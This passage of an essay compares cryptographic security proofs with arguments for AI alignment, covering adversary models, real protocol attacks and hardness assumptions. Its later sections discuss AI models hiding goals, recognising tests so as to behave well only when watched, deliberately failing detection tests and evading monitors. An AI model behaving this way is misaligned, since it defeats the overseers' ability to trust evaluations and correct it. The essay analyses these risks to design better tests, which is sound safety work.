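Damgård gives an example of using a proof while admitting its limits. An adversary records all encrypted traffic on a network, then breaks into some computers, choosing each one based on what it has already read. Each computer has an independent key, so it seems obvious that the adversary can read only the messages sent to the computers it has broken into. But Damgård knew of no proof of this for ordinary public-key encryption. The known methods with a proof are much less efficient, because the sender and receiver must exchange extra messages and create new keys every time. He accepts that practitioners will use the more efficient method, as long as they understand that they are relying on intuition. He also says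 that only a very naive person would conclude that no attack exists because nobody can think of one.

The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Goldreich also considers the term "provable security" inappropriate, though his reason is that "provable" adds nothing to a valid claim of security. Koblitz and Menezes approvingly quote Jonathan Katz's view that it would be snobbery to reject cryptographic proofs for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics. But Katz was not their ally. Bernstein's *The HMAC brawl* (2012) quotes him as sharing other researchers' concern that a major conference had invited Menezes to speak about his criticisms.

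They disagree more seriously about what to do when a model leaves something out. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, a 2007 blog post, says that researchers should check their proofs more carefully and develop models that include timing and other leaks. Koblitz and Menezes think it hopeless to model every leak. They object that theorems about leaks typically assume a limit, such as the attacker learning at most half the bits of a key, although nobody can be sure that a real device stays within that limit. Changing a protocol to fit such a theorem can also complicate it and give attackers more to exploit.

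TLS partly supports both sides. The models improved, since the 2011 proof dealt with padding, which Krawczyk had ignored. But the proof could only state the condition about rejections, and it took an attack to show that real software didn't meet it.

### MIRI on proofs about AI

MIRI applied these lessons to AI in its 2013 essay, which gives three reasons why the term "provable security" misleads people: the underlying problem may not be hard, the formal requirements may not cover everything an attacker can do, and the proof may be wrong. As examples of the second, MIRI cites attacks that use error messages or measure a computer's power consumption or radiation. As an example of the third, it describes a 2007 digital signature scheme that had a four-page security proof. Other researchers easily broke the scheme two years later because the proof contained an unnoticed error.

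MIRI concluded that nobody can be certain that an AI is "provably friendly". It still wanted proofs, which it considered more precise than any other method and a useful complement to testing.

The essay quotes a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky says that, if the axioms are consistent, a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An informal argument with ten thousand independent steps, each 99.99% likely to be right, has only about a 37% chance of being right throughout. Computers can now check long proofs and catch errors like the one in the signature scheme. But checking Lindell's proof by computer would not have revealed that real Bluetooth devices calculate their six digits differently.

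MIRI summed up its position as saying that a friendly AI might work if its designers prove it correct and definitely won't if they don't. Cryptography's record doesn't support the claim that a system without a proof will definitely fail. SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and Miller helps develop the most widely used version. In *Terrapin attack and strict kex*, he says that as far as he knows, nobody had proved anything about SSH's security before it became a standard. He still thinks it has done "pretty well", apart from its CBC modes. However, SSH's developers can fix it after an attack, while MIRI was writing about a self-improving AI, whose designers might not get that chance.

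### Dai's question and the SSH test

Wei Dai, who has worked on cryptography himself, asked Christiano in a comment why the field's history didn't make him more pessimistic. Another comment gives reasons for the worry. Cryptographers took decades to define security precisely, and attackers broke all the earliest public-key schemes that people used. Alignment may take longer, because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments harder to run. In the meantime, methods that are only nearly right could do harm by making people feel safe.

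Christiano first answered that theorists, and even laypeople with some theoretical background like himself, can usually name the attacks a security proof leaves open. He also thought that people don't expect these proofs to rule out every attack.

Experts have sometimes promised more than Christiano supposed, as Krawczyk did when he called practical implementations safe. But Christiano was largely right that theorists knew about the weaknesses. Paterson and his colleagues named the condition that the 2013 attack on TLS later exploited. In 2000 and 2003, researchers published attacks that used points on the wrong curve, and a 2008 patent explained how to use one against Bluetooth. The new version of the attack was also simple, and Trail of Bits' *You could have invented that Bluetooth attack* (2018) says that an average person can understand it completely.

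Christiano also proposed a test, which was to compare a security proof for SSH with a modern implementation. He listed four possible results:

1. The proof has no important weakness.
2. People already know of one.
3. An interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.
4. An expert could find one with significant effort.

He guessed that the second was true, or failing that the third.

Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, in effect carried out this test. In SSH, the sender and receiver each count messages, and the sender uses its count to calculate each encrypted message's authentication tag. If an attacker deletes a message, the counts no longer match and the next tag fails. Earlier researchers had proved this scheme secure assuming that both counts are zero when encryption begins, but SSH starts counting during the unencrypted handshake and doesn't reset them.

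An attacker can therefore insert a harmless message into the greeting, which puts the receiver's count one ahead. The attacker then deletes the first encrypted message, so the counts agree again and neither side notices. Deleting that message can, for example, turn off a protection against attackers who study the timing of a user's keystrokes. An internet scan found that 71.6% of SSH servers supported a vulnerable type of encryption.

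This result is closest to Christiano's fourth possibility. Miller wrote of the time before the attack, "So we all thought it was safe." The false assumption was hard to see because the paper with the main proof left out the detailed algorithms, which appeared elsewhere. A researcher had already described a similar attack on a draft of TLS 1.3 in a 2015 email, and the designers of TLS had responded by resetting the counts. Nobody seems to have applied the idea to SSH for another eight years.

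So Christiano's first answer holds fairly well for kinds of attack and less well for particular systems. It also offers limited comfort, because TLS's designers knew about the timing difference and judged it harmless, and most Bluetooth manufacturers chose a precaution against an older version of the attack. AI developers could make similar decisions, especially if they are in a hurry.

SSH also provides evidence on whether better adversary models help. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) lets the adversary change the message counts and considers three levels of knowledge about the text. The table shows whether several SSH encryption methods still guarantee that messages arrive complete and in order.

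| Method of encryption | Attacker sees only encrypted text | Attacker also knows the text | Attacker chooses the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Encrypt-and-MAC with CBC | Secure | Secure | Broken |
| Encrypt-and-MAC with CTR | Secure | Broken | Broken |
| Encrypt-then-MAC, and ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The original attack affected none of the methods in the first three rows, but the researchers used the new model to show that two of them are insecure against a more capable attacker. One of the "broken" entries, for CBC, reflects a new attack that they found during this work. This supports the view that researchers should respond to a gap by improving the model. Developers can also change the system to fit the model. Bäumer (2024) notes in the slides *Terrapin Attack* that the old proofs hold once SSH's developers apply their fix.

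### If nothing is looking for the gap

Christiano's second answer was that alignment is mostly about not creating an adversary, a contrast with security that Arbital's *AI safety mindset* also draws.

The Bluetooth case shows why the difference might matter. No honest device sends a point with y = 0, because Bluetooth's curve contains no such point. If nobody had looked for the flaw, it could have stayed in billions of devices indefinitely without causing harm.

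But developers who hope that gaps in their safeguards will stay harmless in the same way need some reason to believe that their model isn't looking for them. That reason will come from an analysis of training, but the analysis also simplifies what happens and may leave out whatever makes the model adversarial. Even a perfectly aligned model will have outside attackers, and mismatches can also cause harm without any adversary. Bridges have fallen because of resonance, in which small repeated pushes build up into large movements. An engineer who left resonance out of the calculations could have proved such a bridge safe.

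Christiano would want more than this second answer. When Dai asked whether he would want "alignment proofs" before using an algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic, he said he would want proofs of whichever key properties can be proved, along with demonstrations of how the system might fail if important claims were wrong. He would also want experiments that make the training procedure as bad as possible while keeping every condition the safety argument depends on. If a model trained that way misbehaves, the argument must be missing something.

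### What to ask about an alignment technique

Anyone judging an alignment technique can look for omissions in its adversary model by asking about access, inputs, time span and goals.

**What access does the real adversary have?** The usual definitions of encryption security assume that an attacker submits a complete message before seeing any of it encrypted. With a smart card, an attacker may be able to submit one block, see it encrypted, and only then choose the next. Joux, Martinet and Valette showed that CBC encryption is insecure against such an attacker. Similarly, developers may test a chatbot's safeguards with a fixed list of harmful requests, but real users can read each refusal and reword the next request, and some may be able to train the model further. Tests with a fixed list give little evidence of how well the safeguards would work against either group.

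**Which inputs does the model assume are well formed?** Lindell's devices always received points on the correct curve. A developer might similarly show that a monitor catches harmful instructions in English text, even though the AI agent it watches also reads images, code and files that strangers prepared.

**When does the analysis start and stop?** The security proofs for SSH covered only what happened after encryption began, but the attacker had changed the message count before then. Developers who test an agent only in fresh sessions won't see what happens when it reads notes that it or an attacker saved earlier. They may also stop testing too early to see harm that builds up over months.

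A real adversary may have goals that the adversary model leaves out. The standard definition of a secure digital signature, from 1984, concerns forgery. At the time, there was no reason to worry that someone might claim another person's signature as their own. In an online lottery, however, a cheat could wait for the winning ticket and then create a key that makes the winner's signature appear to be the cheat's. Some signature schemes that meet the 1984 definition allow this. In 2015, researchers found that the same attack worked against a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website. Likewise, a monitor that reliably stops an AI model from copying its own weights may do nothing to stop the model from giving subtly bad advice about how to train its successor.

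## Checking the assumptions a guarantee rests on

Even when an adversary model matches the real system exactly, a security proof depends on an unproved assumption. Rabin's scheme, for example, is secure only if factoring is hard. We therefore have to judge the assumption as well as the proof.

### What makes an assumption trustworthy

The factoring assumption is worth relying on for several reasons. It can be stated in one sentence, and if it is false, someone could show this by factoring a large number. Mathematicians have looked for fast methods for decades without finding one that works on large enough numbers. The assumption is also about numbers in general, so Rabin's proof adds something to it, unlike a "proof" that a scheme is secure which starts by assuming that it is.

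In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor studied how people could learn that an assumption is false. He imagined a public challenge that anyone who could break the assumption could solve, and classified assumptions by how much work it would take to check a solution.

The assumption that factoring is hard belongs to Naor's best class, "efficiently falsifiable", because anyone can check claimed factors by multiplying them. The assumption behind ElGamal encryption, that nobody can tell real masks from random ones, takes more work to refute. If an attacker claims to guess right 51% of the time, it takes roughly 20,000 guesses to rule out luck. Naor called an assumption "falsifiable" if the checking time may grow in this way as the attacker's advantage shrinks, and "somewhat falsifiable" if the checker may also have to work as long as the attacker did.

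Some assumptions fit none of these classes. In 1991, Damgård proposed one in which a person is given two points, P and aP, but not the number a. He assumed that the only feasible way to produce another such pair, Q and aQ, is to pick a number r and multiply both points by it, so anyone who produces a pair must know r. Producing a pair doesn't refute the assumption, because someone who knows r can produce one too. To refute it, a critic would have to show that some program produces pairs and that nobody could extract r by examining how the program works. Bellare and Palacio refuted a close relative of the assumption in 2004, but only by assuming that another problem was hard.

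### Assumptions made to fit one scheme

In *Cryptographic Assumptions: A Position Paper* (2016), Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai warned that new assumptions were multiplying and that some were hard to separate from the schemes they supported. They wanted cryptographers to rely on assumptions independent of any particular scheme. A practical advantage is that many people have reason to attack an assumption that many schemes share.

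Multilinear maps illustrate the danger. With the Diffie-Hellman method that Bluetooth uses, two people can agree on a key after each publishes one point. For four people to do the same, they need a function e that combines three points so that

e(bP, cP, dP) = e(P, P, P)^(bcd)

The four people choose secret numbers a, b, c and d, and publish aP, bP, cP and dP. Each person then applies e to the other three people's points and raises the result to the power of their own secret number, so all four arrive at e(P, P, P)^(abcd).

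Between 2013 and 2015, researchers proposed three designs that approximated such a function for any number of people, and a repaired version of one of them. For each of the four, they assumed that outsiders couldn't work out the shared key. By 2016, other researchers had disproved all four assumptions, and the one behind the repaired version had lasted only a few months.

The designs hid each number under random noise. They also included a public tool for checking whether a hidden number was zero, which people needed to extract the same key from results with different noise. Attackers used the tool on combinations they knew were zero, and the exact outputs gave them equations for the designs' secrets.

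Many early methods for scrambling programs in the way that worries ARC relied on these maps. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai gave a method that relied instead on four assumptions cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

### Pretending that a hash function is random

Cryptographers also make assumptions that they know are false. A common one concerns hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short output. Many proofs need the output to be completely random, but a real hash function is a short program that always gives the same output for the same input. In *How to prove false statements?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains how researchers get around this with the random oracle model:

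1. They imagine a box that contains a random output for every possible input. For inputs of just 256 bits, the box would need 2²⁵⁶ entries, so nobody could build it.
2. Everyone, including the attacker, has to send inputs to the box to learn the outputs. Nobody can look inside.
3. The researchers prove that the scheme is secure in this imaginary world.
4. Developers replace the box with a real hash function, such as SHA-256, whose code anyone can read.

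Some security proofs model a hash function as a random oracle, a box that returns a random but fixed output for each input. These proofs no longer apply once a real hash function replaces the box. In 1998, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that a signature scheme can be secure with the box and insecure with every real hash function. A simplified version of their idea starts with a secure signature scheme and adds a contrived rule. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a computer program and runs it on its own text. If the result matches the box's output for that text, the signer reveals the private key.

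In the imaginary world, the rule is harmless. An attacker has to write the program without knowing what the box will return for it, so each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching. But if the signer uses SHA-256, the attacker can send the code of SHA-256 as the message, so the two results match and the signer gives away the key. The same trick works with any other hash function, so developers can't prevent it by choosing a better one.

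Practitioners kept using the model. As Green describes it, they agreed not to deploy schemes that did obviously stupid things, and ordinary schemes mostly worked well. When a hash function did cause a failure, it was usually because of a visible flaw, such as a known pair of inputs with the same output.

Other idealised models have a poorer record. Koblitz and Menezes consider it much riskier to treat the points of an elliptic curve as featureless objects, as Lindell did in his Bluetooth proof. A false assumption can therefore be useful if people know from experience where it fails, but that experience may not apply to new kinds of scheme.

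### The attack on Fiat-Shamir

Proof systems, for example, let a server convince other people that it ran a program correctly without their having to run it again. In the original form, the server commits to a claim, a verifier sends a random number as a challenge, and the server has to give an answer that fits both. A false claim survives only a tiny fraction of possible challenges, and the server can't predict which challenge it will get.

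In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to remove the conversation. The server hashes its own messages and uses the output as the challenge, so anyone can check the proof later. This method is secure in the random oracle model. Blockchain companies now use such proofs to confirm large batches of transactions, and Green says that billions of dollars depend on them.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a widely studied standard proof system that was used in practice. For any hash function, they could write a program and get the system to accept a false claim about its output. In a simplified version of the attack, a program outputs two numbers (u, v), and the verifier checks only the value of u + rv, where r is a challenge computed with the hash function. A dishonest server claims that the output is (5, 0), so the value should be 5. The program contains the code of the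 hash function and uses it to work out in advance that r will be 3. It then outputs (2, 1). Since 2 + 3 × 1 = 5, the check succeeds, although the claim is false. If r were truly random and came from a large range, the chance of it being 3 would be negligible.

Earlier counterexamples used schemes that researchers had designed to fail, but this one needed only a strange program run on an ordinary proof system. Practitioners can no longer protect themselves just by inspecting the proof system, because someone may run a malicious program on it.

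Inspecting what the program calculates isn't enough either. The researchers showed how to rewrite any program so that it gives the same outputs, but a proof of a false output can still pass verification.

At best, according to Green, this means developers have to look for an unusual kind of bug in programs they should be checking anyway. It would be worse if an attacker could disguise the bug so that no reviewer could recognise it. In the worst case, which he thinks unlikely, one malicious program could undermine proofs about honest ones. This might happen because companies combine proofs by writing a program that checks thousands of them and then proving that they ran it correctly.

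A system can block the original trick by accepting only programs too simple to calculate the hash. But a program that checks other proofs has to calculate the hash, so this defence would rule out the usual way of combining proofs.

### When the experts include AI

People trust most hardness assumptions because many experts have tried and failed to break them. In 2026, AI models gave cryptographers reason to ask how thoroughly those experts had searched for attacks.

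Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was fairly far along in becoming a standard. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that the attack roughly halves the scheme's security in bits. For example, an attack expected to take 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 2⁶⁴. He is most concerned that the model needed no new mathematics, but applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. He thinks too few people have studied the problems behind public-key encryption for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain, even for RSA.

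In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that a basic kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several of the new standards for resisting quantum computers. The table compares these results with the undisclosed weaknesses the two companies announced in December.

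| Target | What AI found | Practical effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | An attack that halves its security in bits | Standardisation is now very unlikely |
| A weakened version of the AES cipher, with 7 rounds instead of at least 10 | A modest improvement on a 2013 attack | None; the attack needs 2⁸⁹ operations |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | It is false | None; the new method is no better than trying every possibility on any input that fits in a computer |
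| Structured lattices | A quantum attack whose cost grows much more slowly than expected | None; on the smallest standard versions, it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations |
| Undisclosed cryptography now in use | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | No immediate threat to the public, but the US government wants faster replacement |

The figures show that an assumption can be false without anyone being able to exploit it. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method searches exhaustively whenever the puzzle has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The lattice estimate comes from *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries. They expect the attack to improve but don't know whether it will ever threaten the standards.

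The results also differ in how easily people can check them, as Naor's classes would suggest. The designers of HAWK had published a weakened version as a challenge, and the attack breaks it in a few hours, so anyone can check the result by running the code. Nobody can run the AES attack, so experts have to check the analysis, and Green warns that AI models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real results.

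A failed search for weaknesses is better evidence that a problem is hard if the search was likely to find any that existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a newly proposed problem is secretly easy. If experts would have found the weakness 90% of the time, their failure reduces that chance to 1.1%. If they would have found it only half the time, the chance is still 5.3%. Judging by HAWK, the second figure may be closer for recent schemes. If an AI model that would find 90% of the weaknesses people miss then searches and finds nothing, the chance falls from 5.3% to about 0.6%. AI searches can therefore increase confidence in the assumptions that survive them, though by less than this if the AI mostly repeats methods that people have already tried.

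Goldwasser (2026) similarly argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the absence of known attacks is not enough and confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Outsiders can learn from a failed search only if someone reports it. When Anthropic said it had found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, CIRG treated this as meaningful evidence that the lattices are secure. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. If a company says nothing about a system, outsiders can't tell whether it looked and found nothing, never looked, or is keeping an attack secret.

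### The December announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. Developers can't remove such weaknesses by correcting a software error. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses don't affect the US standards designed to resist quantum computers and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

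They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say how much an attack would cost. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from an earlier government warning that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Bluetooth uses one of these curves. Valsorda thinks RSA might still be safe for a while and the attack runs on ordinary computers. Nobody with access to the findings has publicly confirmed this. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and advises people to assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

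If Valsorda is right, the assumption that failed was a good one by the standards above. It was simple, falsifiable and independent of any one scheme, and experts had attacked it for decades. Those qualities make failure less likely, but people who rely on an assumption also need a way to replace it. CIRG recommends designing systems so that developers can replace individual schemes quickly.

### How one broken assumption affects the rest

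Prince's advice covers RSA even though RSA may be unaffected. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, explained why doubt about one assumption spreads to others. He imagined Jenny, a genius who breaks one assumption on a list and proves that she has done so without revealing which one. Cryptographers know how to construct such proofs, and she could publish hers anonymously.

Let δᵢ be the probability that people previously gave to assumption i being broken. After Jenny's announcement, the probability for each assumption on the list is at least

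δᵢ / (sum of δ for everything on the list)

If the list has three assumptions and each had a 1% chance of being broken, each now has at least a 33% chance. Two of them are as sound as before, but only Jenny knows which two. For someone with $1 billion protected by one of the assumptions, the expected loss rises from $10 million to at least $333 million.

The loss of trust can do damage by itself. Suppose Bob signs a financial commitment using a scheme whose security depends on a lattice problem being hard, and Jenny proves that she can either solve that problem or factor large numbers. Even if she can only factor, Bob can now deny having signed, because an outsider can't rule out a forgery. Jenny could also profit by betting on the resulting market turmoil, which might be safer than using the attack.

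Anthropic and OpenAI had no such aim, and they limited the doubt by saying which standards were unaffected. But people can lose trust with even less information. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours before the lattice papers appeared, including false claims that someone had broken RSA.

One broken assumption can also weaken another. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses OpenAI's refutation to derive a new attack on structured lattices. The attack is far too slow to use, but few people would have expected a result about logic puzzles to affect encryption.

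Wikström recommends combining schemes so that the result stays secure if at least one of them does. This works best when the schemes rest on unrelated assumptions. Factoring and the problem behind Diffie-Hellman are related, so a single discovery might break both, while lattice problems seem fairly independent of them. Jenny could still cast doubt on a combination of two schemes without breaking either. She could break a third assumption, then prove that she had broken "the first or the third" and "the second or the third", although people might guess that it was the third.

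### Testing an assumption about AI models

Arguments that an AI model is safe also rely on unproved assumptions, such as that training does not favour hidden goals. This assumption does badly by cryptographers' standards, because researchers disagree about what counts as a goal, and a model that hides one well may leave no evidence that anyone can check. Like Damgård's assumption about r, it is a claim about what is inside the adversary, and it is also close to what the developer wants to conclude.

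A narrower version is easier to test. A developer could train 100 models in the same way from different random starting points and ask a team of investigators to look for hidden goals. A single clear discovery would show that this kind of training can produce them. Finding none would be weak evidence until the team had shown that it could find hidden goals that others had planted. If the team finds 80% of planted goals and none in the 100 models, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 4% of models trained this way have a hidden goal, provided that goals that arise in training are no harder to find than planted ones.

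Developers may also assume that a model cannot tell tests from real use. A model that can tell them apart could behave well only during tests. We can check this assumption with a game like Shoup's. A tester tosses a coin to choose a transcript from either a test or a real conversation, and the model guesses which it is. If the model does clearly better than chance, the assumption is false.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues ran a similar study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given one test and one real example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The general assumption that models can't tell tests from real use was therefore already false for a leading model of 2025.

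A developer could instead make the weaker claim that its model cannot recognise the developer's own, more realistic tests. The same game can test this claim, but a poor score wouldn't prove it, because the model, unlike a cryptographic adversary, might guess wrong on purpose to hide its ability. Testers could train a copy of the model to win the game. If the copy also failed after a serious effort to train it, the claim would be more credible.

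An average score can also hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a model recognises 1% of real conversations with certainty and labels everything else a test. On an even mix of real and test transcripts, it would be right only 50.5% of the time, and testers who only counted right answers would need about 90,000 transcripts to notice the ability. But over a million real conversations, it would correctly detect 10,000 times that nobody was testing it. Testers would do better to look at the transcripts that the model labels real. In an even mix of 2,000 transcripts, it would pick out about ten and be right every time, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tries.

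Outsiders can't easily try this, because developers hold most of the real conversations and have to protect users' privacy. Evidence also builds up more slowly than it does for factoring, because generations of mathematicians can work on the same number, while a new model may detect signs that its predecessor missed, or its training data may describe the tests. Developers would have to repeat the game for each new model.

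They could also avoid relying on this assumption alone, much as Wikström recommends combining schemes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can recognise tests and a 10% chance that it can evade monitoring while in use. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But greater capability could help a model do either, so they may not be independent. If a model that recognises tests has a 50% chance of evading monitoring, the chance of both is 5%.

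## Putting numbers on a guarantee

A guarantee can rest on a sound assumption and an accurate adversary model and still be useless because it contains no numbers. In the security game that Shoup describes, a scheme is secure if every efficient adversary's advantage becomes negligible as the key gets longer. This asymptotic guarantee means that some key length is long enough, but it doesn't specify which.

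Suppose the best attack on a scheme takes 2^(k/50) steps, where k is the length of the key in bits. That number grows faster than any polynomial in k, so the scheme can count as secure. But with a 1,000-bit key, the attack takes 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which a phone could finish in a moment. Users would need 6,400-bit keys to raise that to 2¹²⁸ steps.

### The case for concrete security

In the 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway began to prove theorems about specific attack times and probabilities, an approach known as concrete security. Rogaway writes in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that cryptographers had until then associated provable security with asymptotic analysis and inefficient designs. Bellare argued in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (1999) that practitioners need to know how much computation a scheme can withstand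 and how long its keys should be. Theoreticians could answer that anyone can work out these figures from their proofs, but he thought this attitude hid the value of improving them.

One of their results concerns CBC-MAC, a way of authenticating messages. The sender chains the blocks of a message together, much as in CBC encryption, and uses the last encrypted block as a tag. If an attacker has seen q tagged messages of n blocks each, and the cipher works on l-bit blocks, the attacker's chance of forging a tag for a new message is at most

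ε + (3q²n² + 1) / 2^l

where ε is the chance of detecting that the cipher isn't a random function. With 64-bit blocks and messages of 1,024 blocks, the second term is 0.07% after 65,536 messages and 19% after about a million, so users can decide when to change their key. With 128-bit blocks, it is only about 10⁻²⁰ after a million messages.

Bellare regards attacks and proofs as complementary, since an attack sets an upper bound on a scheme's security and a proof sets a lower bound. A known attack breaks CBC-MAC after about 2^(l/2) messages, and the proof roughly rules out a break with fewer, so users know fairly precisely how secure it is.

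### The tightness gap

Most concrete guarantees pass through a security reduction, which may weaken them on the way. Suppose an attacker breaks a scheme in time T with probability ε, and the reduction uses that attacker to solve the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is

T′ε / (Tε′)

Including the probabilities allows a fair comparison between fast attacks that rarely work and slow ones that usually do. For example, Rabin's weaker machine finds roots for one number in a thousand, and his method uses it to factor n in about 2,000 times as many steps as the machine takes. The gap is 2,000 × 1/1,000 = 2. The reduction is tight because nearly all of the extra work makes up for the machine's low success rate.

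Suppose the gap is 2⁴⁰ and the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps. The proof then guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2¹²⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 11 trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps but only about ten years for 2⁸⁸. To guarantee 2¹²⁸ steps, the designer would have to base the scheme on a problem that takes 2¹⁶⁸ steps, which means longer keys and slower software.

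Designers rarely do this. In a 2012 talk, *Another Look at Provable Security*, Menezes gave the example of a common type of RSA signature, for which Bellare and Rogaway had published a proof. The gap in their proof is the number of hashes the attacker computes, which might be 2⁶⁰. If solving the RSA problem with a 1,024-bit modulus takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the proof guarantees only that forging a signature takes at least 2²⁰. Raising the guarantee to 2⁸⁰ would take a modulus of at least 4,000 bits, and Menezes remarked that nobody would take such advice seriously. Coron improved on Bellare and Rogaway's proof by reducing the gap to the number of signatures the attacker obtains, which is usually far smaller, so part of the original gap was a weakness of the proof rather than of the signatures.

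Asymptotic theorems can hide even larger losses. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a secret number modulo n, a product of two primes, and outputting the last few bits of each result. An asymptotic theorem shows that it can safely output on the order of log log n bits per squaring. The theorem leaves the constant factor unspecified, so it doesn't show that nine bits are safe when n has 768 bits, as some people inferred because log₂ log₂ n is then about 9.6. When Koblitz and Menezes put these figures into the two best concrete theorems, neither covered any real attacker. One guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time is less than a huge negative number, and the other only against attackers who take a minute fraction of a single step.

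Many lattice schemes rely on a theorem by Oded Regev, which shows that anyone who can solve typical instances of one lattice problem can use a quantum computer to solve the hardest instances of another. In *Another look at tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) calculated that, for one reasonable choice of parameters, the second task takes 2⁵⁰⁴ times as long as the first. The theorem can therefore rule out an attack only if the hardest instances take more than 2⁵⁰⁴ steps. Such schemes may still be secure, but the evidence for a particular key length has to come from attempts to break them.

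The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS acknowledged that their asymptotic proof couldn't support any particular choice of parameters. They based the parameters on the best known attacks on the underlying problem of solving systems of quadratic equations, and claimed 128-bit security. In 2019, Kales and Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures in about 2⁹⁵ steps rather than 2¹²⁸, a reduction by a factor of nearly nine billion. The attack is consistent with the proof because the number of steps it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the parameters.

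A large gap doesn't always indicate a weakness, because a better proof may close it. Choosing the design with the tighter proof can be a mistake. Suppose an attacker wants any one user's private key. For one kind of elliptic-curve encryption, there is a tight proof that this is as hard as finding a particular user's key if all users share a curve. There is no such proof if each user picks a different curve. Koblitz and Menezes think it defies common sense to conclude that sharing a curve is safer. But they think designers should take a large gap seriously until someone has ruled out an attack that exploits it.

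### When a stronger adversary doesn't give a stronger result

The numbers also depend on which attackers the definition includes. The best-known dispute about this is over HMAC, which TLS, SSH and many other protocols use to authenticate messages. Bellare (2006) studied a close relative, NMAC, in *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC*.

Hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 process a message block by block, using a smaller compression function, f, whose output feeds into the next step. In NMAC, two people share two secret keys. The sender hashes the message using one key as the starting value, then hashes the result using the other. An earlier security proof assumed that attackers couldn't find two messages with the same hash. By 2006, researchers could do this for MD5 and had published a method for SHA-1 that was faster than brute force, though still too slow to carry out. Bellare's proof assumed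 only that nobody can tell f with a secret key from a random function.

In his theorem, an attacker's advantage against NMAC is at most roughly

q²m × a

where q is the number of messages the attacker sees tagged, m is the maximum number of blocks in a message, and a is the best possible advantage against f. The guarantee runs out when this reaches 1. Bellare assumed that the best attack on f was to guess its c-bit key. His proof allowed time for only about m guesses, so a was about m/2^c, and the guarantee lasted for 2^(c/2)/m messages. For messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, that is 2⁴⁴ messages with MD5 (c = 128) and 2⁶⁰ with SHA-1 (c = 160).

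The proof achieved this short running time by giving its adversary against f the pair of messages most likely to produce the same hash. Such a pair must exist, but the proof gives no practical way to find it, so the pair is built into the adversary. This makes the adversary non-uniform, meaning that it is assumed to have helpful information that exists mathematically but may be infeasible to find.

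In 2012, Koblitz and Menezes objected that if such adversaries are allowed in the proof, the assumption about f must hold against them too. They described one that does much better than guessing keys:

1. For each possible input block, count how many of the 2¹²⁸ keys make some chosen bit of f's output equal to 1.
2. Pick the block with the highest count. Among so many blocks, chance alone ensures that one of them gives a 1 with probability greater than 1/2 + 2⁻⁶⁴.
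3. Ask for the output on that block, and guess "f" if the chosen bit is 1 and "random function" if it is 0.

The attack is only step 3, which takes a single query and has an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁴, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ for guessing one key. Nobody could carry out step 1, but a non-uniform adversary already has its result. With this value of a, the guarantee holds for only 2^(c/4)/√m messages.

The table compares the resulting figures with two others from Bellare's 2014 revision of the paper, again for messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks.

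| Basis of the estimate | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare's original analysis | 2⁴⁴ messages | 2⁶⁰ messages |
| The same proof, with f also facing non-uniform attacks | 2²² | 2³⁰ |
| A version of the proof that uses no unfindable information | 2³⁶ | 2⁴⁷ |
| Best known attack on NMAC | 2⁵⁴ | 2⁷⁰ |

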